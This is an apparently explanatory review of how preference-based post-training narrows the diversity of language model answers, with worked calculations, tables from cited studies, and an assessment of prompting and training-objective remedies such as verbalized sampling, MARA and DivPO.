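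Zhang and colleagues point out that even a perfect reward model would learn this bias, because the labels contain it. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. Skobelev and colleagues contrast this with the sampling errors they studied in SFT, which shrink as the data grow.

It is still unclear how much of the measured loss of diversity comes from typicality bias, and there are other causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving a lighthouse and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model can learn such a pattern by copying its training data, even if annotators don't favour it.

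### From a 60–40 vote to a 98–2 policy

Even when annotators don't favour familiar text, their labels can make a policy's outputs less diverse if a majority prefers one of two possible answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B. To turn these votes into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

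p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

With a 60–40 split, A's reward is log 1.5 = 0.405 higher than B's. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the starting odds by the exponential of this gap divided by β, so

q*(A) / q*(B) = s(A)/s(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting policy gives both answers equal probability, the odds of A over B at β = 0.1 are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained policy gives A 98.3% of the time. At β = 0.01 the odds are 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, so in practice B would never appear. Slocum and colleagues say developers typically choose β between these two values. The result also holds for DPO, which has the same best policy as RLHF.

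| Annotators' split | Minority answer at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 55–45 | 45% | 12% | 1 in 520 million |
| 60–40 | 40% | 1.7% | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 80–20 | 20% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

An exact tie stays a tie at any β, but real votes rarely tie exactly. Slocum and colleagues consider two synonyms between which nobody has a strong preference. If 51% of annotators happen to choose one, a policy trained to the optimum at β = 0.01 will use it 98% of the time.

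The starting policy can offset this only if it strongly favours the minority answer. To end at 50–50 after a 60–40 vote for A at β = 0.1, it would have to start by giving B 58 times as often as A.

Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this kind of effect preference collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which is slightly misleading, because without the penalty B would disappear. β controls both how sharply the policy favours the higher reward and how close it stays to the starting policy. Setting β to 1 would reproduce the votes in this example, but it would also weaken the effect of the reward on everything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose an objective that controls the two separately.

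Favouring the majority can also make a model worse at problems that have a single right answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only the coordinate solutions work. A policy that kept the 60–40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in 16 attempts. A policy that used classical geometry 98.3% of the time and coordinates 1.7% of the time would have a 24% chance of doing so.

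For more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues show that p becomes the share of people who like that answer best, provided the preferences fit an extended version of the same model. If people's favourites among the three pieces of advice split 50–30–20, and the starting policy does too, the best policy at β = 0.1 recommends the rota 99.6% of the time. The reward for exactly matching a written reference gave the rota 91% at the same β. Preference labels can narrow a policy more than references do because Bradley–Terry turns the 50–30 split into a reward gap of 0.51, while exact matching turns it into a gap of 0.2.

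### What a single reward leaves out

A 60–40 vote for answer A over answer B can come from very different groups. In one group, everyone finds the two answers nearly equal and would choose A about 60% of the time if asked repeatedly. In another, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same rewards in both cases, so the policy gives A 98.3% of the time for either group. This matters very little to people in the first group, but 40% of people in the second almost never get the answer they want.

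When there are several answers, pooling preferences from annotators who judge by different criteria can also favour a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) showed that standard preference learning then implicitly ranks answers by a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets a point for each option ranked below it. Skobelev and colleagues contrast this with recovering a quality score that everyone shares.

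Suppose annotators rank the three pieces of advice and the bland answer M, "Talk to them and find an arrangement that suits you both":

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | M | B | C |
| 30% | B | M | C | A |
| 20% | C | M | B | A |

M gets 2 points from every annotator, while B averages 1.6, A (the rota) 1.5 and C 0.9. M wins although it is nobody's first choice, and the rota comes third although it is the favourite of half the annotators. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons between every pair ranks the answers in the same order. If the answers start with equal probabilities and β = 0.1, the resulting policy would give M about 98% of the time.

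These rankings are invented, and the rota would win under different ones. But they show that preference labels can lead to bland, middle-ground answers, just as partial credit for similarity to references can. For this to happen, each annotator only has to find M more acceptable than the advice they dislike.

### Reward models where people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model describes what a reward model would learn if every pair of answers had many votes. Real reward models have to predict how people would judge new answers, and their predictions may be poor when people disagree.

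To study this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human labels on answers to 50 open-ended requests. The requests came from Infinity-Chat, their collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 labels. For each of 10 pairs of answers per request, 25 people said which answer they preferred and how strongly, for another 12,500. Most preference datasets have far fewer labels per item.

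People often disagreed about which answer was better, and some pairs drew nearly equal support for every option. Jiang and colleagues compared the average human judgement with scores from 6 reward models, 4 set-ups that use a language model as judge, and 56 language models, whose scores they derived from how predictable each answer was. The table gives correlations for some of these, first over all 500 pairs, then over the 325 that divided people most.

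| Source of the score | All pairs | Most contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skywork 27B reward model, first version | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o as judge of overall quality | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Prometheus as judge of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, predictability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.27 |

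Agreement also fell among answers that people rated about equally good. Of the 500 pairs, Jiang and colleagues selected the 300 that most annotators considered similar in quality. On these pairs, the Tulu reward model's correlation halved to 0.21, though GPT-4o's fell only from 0.24 to 0.18. GPT-4o's correlation was also fairly stable for ratings of single answers, at 0.43 over all 750 answers and 0.38 over the 75 that divided people most.

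Some of this fall would happen even with a good reward model. If people split almost evenly on every pair in a group, their average preferences hardly differ from pair to pair, which leaves little variation for the model's scores to predict. Chance also accounts for more of that variation, because with 25 annotators, the measured share of votes for an answer has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. So the lower correlations don't prove that reward models are worse at scoring contested answers.

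Jiang and colleagues' larger concern is that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally. Correlations don't measure this directly, because they don't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. A better test would check whether those gaps shrink towards zero as human ratings become equal. The concern is still reasonable, since a reward model always returns a number, even when there is little evidence to base it on. An arbitrary gap of 0.3 between two equally good answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 20 at β = 0.1. Annotators' random errors partly cancel out, but a fixed reward model scores the same answer higher every time.

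The last row of the table fits the typicality hypothesis. If higher scores mean more predictable text, people's choices matched predictability more closely than they matched any of the judges or five of the six reward models. Length could explain some of this, as it could in HelpSteer.

The three main results that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute in *Artificial Hivemind* concern how similar models' answers are and whether prompting can help, not the annotation experiment.

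### When consensus is the right target

Developers often want to favour the majority. Suppose 10% of annotators prefer "throw the plates away" to "propose a rota", perhaps because they misread the question or found the answer funny. A policy that represented annotators in proportion would produce this bad answer one time in ten. At β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, the best policy produces it about once in 3.5 billion answers. The exponent that removes good minority answers also removes answers that only a few careless annotators liked.

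Slocum and colleagues accept this argument. In the preference dataset from their chat experiments, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this to random error. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each annotator independently recognises it 60% of the time. A majority of 25 annotators would then be right about 85% of the time, so a policy that follows the majority filters out much of the noise. In Slocum and colleagues' mathematics experiments, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, while their more varied models did better on hard problems when allowed many attempts.

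Some of the variety that models lose consists of errors, but on most of the tasks that Karouzos and colleagues checked, removing errors explained less than half of the fall in diversity.

Whether to follow the majority depends on why people disagree. The majority is usually a good guide if people are making mistakes about a translation, but if they want different things from a flatmate, its advice is wrong for many of them. Votes alone can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again would help, because random errors vary between occasions while settled preferences mostly stay the same.

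Many preference datasets have too few annotators per item to reveal that people disagree. Jiang and colleagues note that existing datasets typically have only about three. If opinion is split 60–40, all three annotators will agree 28% of the time, and 35% of the time most of them will choose the answer that is less popular in the wider population.

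## How alike are current models' answers, and can prompting widen them?

Studies of training stages compare a model with its own earlier versions, so they can't show whether a second model would answer differently. Jiang and colleagues, who also collected the human ratings of open-ended answers described earlier, measured how similar answers were within and between models.

Researchers chose 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, had people confirm that each was open-ended, and drew 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. Across the 25 models in their main results, this average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs and 0.9 for 44%.

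Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, averaged 0.81. Both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about 8 models. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. In a September 2026 critique of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

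### One dominant metaphor

The paper's best-known example is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, which seem to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Plots like this reduce each embedding to two dimensions, so answers that differ in other ways can overlap. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation.

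Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a language model to label what each answer compares time to. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had shared 2,150 of their original answers, of which 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Those answers contained 144 different images, or 78 excluding one model that had replied with long lists of ideas.

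The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the models still hardly look varied. If 80.5% of answers use a river, two drawn at random would both use one about 65% of the time. However, of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time was the one on which individual models repeated themselves most.

### How high is 0.8?

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities with those of answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline is easy to exceed, since answers to the same prompt have a median similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, as noted earlier.

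Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering program grouped them by embedding. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 in one of their tests, which is two to three times as high. Some excess similarity evidently remains after allowing for the shared prompt, but its size is less certain because the 61% may be a share of averages, like the 79% above, rather than of individual pairs.

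An average similarity is also hard to turn into a number of ideas. Suppose two answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9, and two answers with different ideas have a similarity of 0.7. An average of 0.8 then means half the pairs share an idea, so the effective number of ideas is 2. If answers with different ideas have a similarity of 0.75 instead, the same average means a third of the pairs share an idea, and the effective number is 3.

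The problem seems to persist in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Their prompts all asked for metaphors, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the original results, but it shows no sign of improvement.

### How alike are people's answers?

Neither team had a usable set of human answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with human answers to the same prompts across 13 languages.

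| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

People's answers to the same prompt also resemble each other, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' point about the baseline. But the models' answers were more alike than people's, and the repetition within each model also appeared with other embedding models and with a measure of wording. If many people ask the same model, the answers they get will be about 0.20 more similar than answers written by different people. If each person asks a different model, the difference is about 0.09, so using several models removes roughly half of the extra similarity.

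Davey and colleagues had only about three human answers per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average over many prompts but too few to show which unusual ideas people have that models lack. Human answers may also vary more than model answers in length, spelling and tone, which would lower their similarity even if the ideas were the same.

The gap between models and people was related to how well a model translated the language. Davey and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between performance and diversity. If so, better models won't necessarily produce more varied output.

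Standard creativity tests give similar evidence. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to these tests were much more alike than people's. The difference remained after they controlled for the structure of the answers.

### What changed in the original paper

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a few weeks after the critique. They had originally written that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters". They now call them visual clusters, and the caption describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. They also say that the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts only gives a sense of scale and isn't a matched baseline.

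Jiang and colleagues changed their conclusion about remedies the most. In the first version, they wrote that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". In the revised version, they call sampling methods an important part of the solution and training another crucial part. They don't appear to have published a separate reply, but they accept much of the criticism through these changes, though the 79% figure still stands.

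The revised paper still calls its main settings "maximally aggressive sampling", which is an overstatement because a temperature of 1.0 doesn't flatten the model's probabilities.

### Higher temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers from a model, but it affects every token, including those with only one good choice. Suppose the earlier policy, which gives one answer 98.3% of the time and another 1.7%, writes 100 tokens per answer, and one of them decides which answer it is. At each of the other 99, the right token has a probability of 99.9% and a single wrong one has 0.1%. The chance of an answer with no wrong tokens is then 91%.

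Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds at each token with their square root. The rarer answer rises from 1.7% to 11.6%, but the chance of an answer with no wrong tokens drops to about 5%, so the added variety is mostly mistakes. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) makes the related point that, in problem solving, a higher temperature changes the tokens but not necessarily the approach.

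Min-p sampling is meant to limit the damage by removing every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. A fraction of 0.1, applied after the temperature change, would work well in this example. It would remove the wrong tokens, which are now about 3% as probable as the right ones, and keep the token that leads to the rarer answer, which is 13% as probable as the one that leads to the more common answer. But if training had made the rarer answer ten times rarer still, min-p would have removed that token too.

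Jiang and colleagues tried min-p with a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% still exceeded 0.7 and 61% exceeded 0.8. If they counted these as they did in the main test, min-p reduced the share above 0.8 by about 18 percentage points.

This result is weak evidence about whether other changes to sampling or prompting can help, because min-p may not increase diversity in the first place. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of human evaluations collected by min-p's own developers, which found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

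### Asking for several answers at once

A user can also get more varied answers by asking for several at once. If a model nearly always gives its most probable response, repeated requests for one joke will usually produce the same joke. But if the request is for five jokes, the most probable response is a list of five different ones. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of lost diversity, developed this into a method called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each.

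They argue that a plain list tends to spread evenly over related answers, while a request for probabilities leads the model to approximate the range it learned in pretraining. They tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers per prompt. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The table gives 100 times the mean embedding distance, averaged over the models.

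| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, then another, and so on | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling increases diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer. Most of that gain came from asking for five answers instead of one (66% of it for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes), and the rest came from also asking for each answer's probability.

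Human ratings suggest that asking for probabilities matters more for stories than the embeddings indicate. People rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, the average was 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of the improvement again came from the list.

The basic method lowers quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, scored the poems around 60 to 66. The method reduced scores by about 4 points for smaller models and 3 for larger ones, compared with about 2 and 1 for a plain list. Asking the model to reason first removed almost all of this drop, and the larger models then scored slightly higher than with single requests. Larger models also gained more diversity. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time because they found that quality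 declines when a prompt asks for too many at once.

Users can also ask for less typical answers, for example by requesting five answers that each have a probability below 0.01. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity increased as this limit fell.

Two further experiments checked whether the extra variety was useful. In one, models played people being urged to give to charity. Verbalized sampling made the distribution of donations more like that of real participants, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems as training data. A small Qwen model scored 40.7% on mathematics tests before training. After training, it scored 34.5% when the problems had been requested one at a time, 42.1% when they had been requested as a plain list, and 45.5% when they came from verbalized sampling.

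### Do the stated probabilities help?

Other researchers have found less benefit from the probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all possible answers did about as well as verbalized sampling or better. With the plain request and up to 50 answers, Llama 8B covered 88.6% of the possible answers to simple questions that have many, and GPT-4o covered 89.8%. Also asking for probabilities changed the figures to 89.8% and 84.3%. Zhang and colleagues' original prompt reached only 79.2% and 68.6%.

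A model can list the answers to these questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' clearest gains over asking for a list were for poems and stories. So the two results don't necessarily conflict. For factual lists, at least, it seems simplest to ask for all the answers.

Diversity scores can also overstate variety when answers are collected as lists. Suppose a model always gives the same list of five jokes, and a researcher collects 30 jokes by requesting the list six times. Only 17% of the pairs of jokes would be identical, compared with 100% for a model that always tells the same joke. The first model looks far more varied, but every user gets the same five jokes, and users who read only the first item all get the same one.

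Drawing one item at random from the list would solve part of this problem. If the model lists a rota, a talk over dinner and separate plates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, software can draw one in those proportions, which gives an effective number of 2.63. But the model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer if asked directly, or how often people would.

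For long answers, it may be better to ask for ideas before asking for full text. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* uses verbalized sampling to generate approaches to a problem, then has the model develop each approach in a separate call. For the flatmate question, the model would first list several courses of action, then write each full answer about one of them. This makes the five answers less likely to repeat the same advice in different words, but it requires one extra call per problem or per list.

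### Rewording a request for one answer

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether prompting can help even when the user wants a single answer. They reworded the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic in five ways. In one, they addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose something else. They drew 50 answers for each combination of 15 models, 12 topics and six prompts (the original and the five rewordings).

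One measure of diversity was effective rank, which, like the Vendi score, counts the independent directions in which a set of embeddings varies. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9. When all the models' answers were pooled, it rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

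The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labeller could classify, but the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of those unclassified answers may have contained new ideas, and others may just have been obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so we can't tell which were which.

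This shows that the similarity scores can change without retraining. It is weak evidence that rewording a request produces more good ideas, and a list is probably a better way to get them.

### Can prompting undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing how people use a finished model. The only such change they tested was switching off written-out reasoning. They cite Verine and colleagues (2025), who found that adjusting temperature couldn't recover diversity lost in training. They didn't ask for several answers or try verbalized sampling, so their results show that training narrowed the models' usual answers but don't show how many other answers the models could give on request.

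Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased diversity after every stage of post-training and brought a post-trained model to 66.8% of its base model's diversity. Much of the diversity that seems lost is therefore still in the model. The remaining third is harder to interpret, because some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, which are not worth recovering.

Prompting alone can leave some of a model's correct answers unused. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that replaces some layers of a post-trained model with the same layers from its base model. On open-ended questions, the altered models gave more varied answers than the ordinary post-trained ones, even when both received the same verbalized sampling prompt, and they kept a high share of correct answers. This held for all three model families tested.

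How well prompting works also depends on what a model can still do after training. Models in Dierking and colleagues' experiments often could no longer recognise answers that expressed the side they weren't trained on. Asking such a model for five views can't do much to widen its answers.

Prompting can therefore reduce the loss of diversity, but it probably can't fully reverse it. Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it means that prompting can't reduce the loss at all. The evidence comes mostly from creative writing and questions whose answers are easy to list. None of these experiments counted how many different good recommendations prompting adds when someone asks for advice, as in the flatmate example.

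In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues also object that relying on sampling methods leaves users to choose and set them up. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can change the prompt without any action from the user. A chat service could have its model list five courses of action in the background, pick one at random and have the model write it up as a full answer. Each request would take longer and cost more. The service would also have to check the list for bad advice before picking, because a method that recovers rare good answers can also recover rare bad ones.

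## Which changes to the training objective keep several answers in use?

Prompting can get more varied answers out of a finished model, but only when the request includes the special prompt. Developers can instead change the training objective so that plain requests get varied answers. Ordinary training with a KL penalty narrows the policy when good answers earn different rewards, and at best keeps the starting policy's bias when they earn the same reward. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the rewards, the pairs of answers used in preference tuning, and the penalty.

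### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues designed a reward under which the best policy gives every good answer the same probability. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), and it changes ordinary reinforcement learning only slightly:

1. Sample a batch of answers and compute the reward R of each.
2. Among the answers whose reward reaches a threshold τ, take the one with the highest probability under the starting policy. This is the anchor, z.
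3. Give every answer y that reaches the threshold the reward R(z) + β(log s(z) − log s(y)), where s is the starting policy's probability. Leave all other rewards alone.
4. Update the policy with these rewards.

For the flatmate question with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for each piece of advice, the rota is the anchor.

| Advice | Starting probability | Adjusted reward | Best policy, ordinary reward | Best policy, MARA |
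|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota (A) | 50% | 1.000 | 50% | 33.3% |
| Talk over dinner (B) | 30% | 1.051 | 30% | 33.3% |
| Separate plates (C) | 20% | 1.092 | 20% | 33.3% |

The bonus exactly cancels the starting bias. B starts with 0.6 times A's probability, and its bonus of 0.051 multiplies its odds relative to A by exp(0.51) = 1.67, which is 1/0.6.

MARA also removes reward gaps among good answers, because every answer above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus. The choice of threshold therefore matters. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.9, and the anchor has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 50%. Another answer that starts at 1% becomes as probable as the anchor if its reward is 0.91, but ends up 150 times less probable if its reward is 0.89.

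In the experiment where a model had to answer 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always produced a model that gave just one of the numbers, while many MARA runs produced one that gave both about equally often. The chat experiment had no natural reward threshold, so GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The table compares MARA with GRPO, including a version with a forward KL penalty. The quality score comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

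| Training | Quality | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The chat results only partly support GX-Chen and colleagues' summary that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. Only the forward version noticeably increased the number of distinct answers, given a standard error of about 0.25. Neither version restored the embedding diversity that training removed.

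One likely reason is that MARA equalises probability across texts rather than across ideas. If 1,000 acceptable texts recommend the rota and 100 recommend separate plates, a model that gives every text equal probability will recommend the rota 91% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues' drug-discovery experiments fit this explanation. MARA raised the average number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. But a count of structurally distinct molecules fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose only from 35 to 36 on the second.

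The method also depends heavily on the reward being accurate. For answers above the threshold, the bonus cancels the pull towards the starting policy, which normally keeps text natural. If a reward model wrongly scores strange text above the threshold, the best policy produces that text as often as any good answer.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

To offset the advantage that common answers gain from being sampled more often, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its share of the current group of samples:

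adjusted reward = r(y) / max(share of y in the group, ε)

The small number ε stops rare answers from getting enormous rewards. Suppose 16 samples recommend a rota eight times, a talk over dinner five times and separate plates three times, and each sample has a reward of 1. Ignoring ε, dividing each reward by the share of samples with the same advice gives adjusted rewards of 2, 3.2 and 5.3. The rewards for each piece of advice then add up to 16, however often it came up.

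*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) supports this approach because it also traces the loss of variety to the updates, not the reward.

In Sinha and colleagues' simplified model, scaled training has an equilibrium where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Answers with equal rewards are equally likely, but answers with low rewards keep some probability too. A hundred bad answers with a reward of 0.05 each would together take 62.5% of the probability, leaving 37.5% for three good answers with a reward of 1 each. The method therefore suits tasks where wrong answers earn exactly zero.

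HypoSpace is a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of all valid solutions that a trained model produced.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

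These gains are large but depend on the settings. With four samples per group, the model found 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than with GRPO, because four samples give little information about which answers are common. Larger groups did better, but the share found did not rise steadily with group size. At ε = 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

The drug-discovery results are harder to trust. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 high-scoring molecules with their method and one with the standard algorithm, REINVENT. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold and found 5,433. Sinha and colleagues' limit of 5,000 evaluations can't explain the difference, because REINVENT found its first 100 molecules in about 1,400 evaluations in the other paper. The setups may differ in some other way, but such a weak baseline makes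 the improvement hard to interpret.

The method is harder to use on open-ended tasks. Among 16 essays, each would have a share of 1/16, so the scaling would do nothing unless someone first grouped them by what they argue.

### Matching a target within the group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a second loss to GRPO instead of changing the rewards. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each answer in a group a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α controls how much the target favours higher rewards. It then compares these targets p with the policy's shares q:

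added loss = λ · average of (p − q)²

To compute q, DMPO takes each answer's average log-probability per token, exponentiates it, and rescales the results to sum to one. If three answers have equal rewards and average log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.8 and −1.1, the targets are one third each and the policy's shares are 44%, 32% and 24%. Training would therefore make the first answer less likely and the third more likely.

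Averaging log-probabilities over tokens prevents long answers from getting tiny shares, but it also hides large differences in how probable the answers are. Suppose two 100-token answers have equal rewards, and their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.1. DMPO computes shares of 52.5% and 47.5%, close to the target of 50% each, but the first answer is about 22,000 (exp(10)) times as probable as the second. So the paper's claim that a perfect match makes the policy sample in proportion to exp(reward/α) doesn't hold for answers of ordinary length.

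DMPO improved the quality of answers. The researchers tested it on ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each solution by comparing it with one from a conventional program, and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO raised the average score from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems given as text and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as pictures. It also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%.

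These results show better exploration during training. They don't show whether the trained model gives more varied answers, because the main experiments score solution quality and don't count how many different solutions the model gives to one problem. During training, DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the researchers interpret as confidence. DMPO can also only match answers that appear in the group, so it doesn't promote good answers that the policy never samples.

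### Choosing different training pairs

DPO learns from pairs of answers, so developers can encourage variety simply by choosing other pairs. The usual practice is to sample several answers, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, propose DivPO, which pairs a rare good answer with a common bad one:

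1. Sample a pool of answers to the prompt and score them.
2. Put the answers with scores near the top in one group and those with scores near the bottom in another. A setting ρ decides how much of the range between the lowest and highest score counts as near.
3. Choose the most unusual answer in the top group as the preferred answer.
4. Choose the least unusual answer in the bottom group as the rejected answer, and train with the ordinary DPO loss.

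Suppose the reward model scores the rota at 0.90, a talk over dinner at 0.85, separate plates at 0.80, the bland "find an arrangement that suits you both" at 0.40, and throwing the plates away at 0.10. The scores span 0.80, so at ρ = 40% the top group includes everything above 0.58 and the bottom group everything below 0.42. DPO would train the model to prefer the rota to throwing the plates away. If separate plates are the rarest good advice and the bland answer is the most common bad advice, DivPO trains the model to prefer separate plates to the bland answer. This pair teaches the model to be less bland but, unlike the DPO pair, doesn't teach it to avoid suggesting that the plates be thrown away.

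Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B to generate random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. For 10,000 outputs, the table shows the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. In this experiment, DivPO measures rarity by word frequency.

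| Training | Different values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, with new samples at every step | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, with new samples at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Training on new samples made DPO much more repetitive and DivPO more varied. But DivPO's output may be too varied for a random population. The last model gave about 6,500 different occupations to 10,000 people, whereas real people often share a job. The reward checked only the format, so it couldn't distinguish a rare occupation from an invented one or from a common one worded oddly.

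For stories, the model listed five words suited to a title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. The original Llama model then turned the lists into one-paragraph stories. Stories from DivPO's lists at ρ = 50% used 921 different words per title, compared with 708 for DPO's lists, but scored lower on quality than stories from the original model's own lists. At ρ = 10%, quality stayed close to DPO's, but the stories used only 737 different words per title. Developers can therefore choose how much quality to lose for more variety, but they can't avoid losing some.

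### Separating variety from the pull of the starting policy

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms with separate strengths, α and β, in a method called soft preference learning:

average reward + α · H(q) − β · H(q, s)

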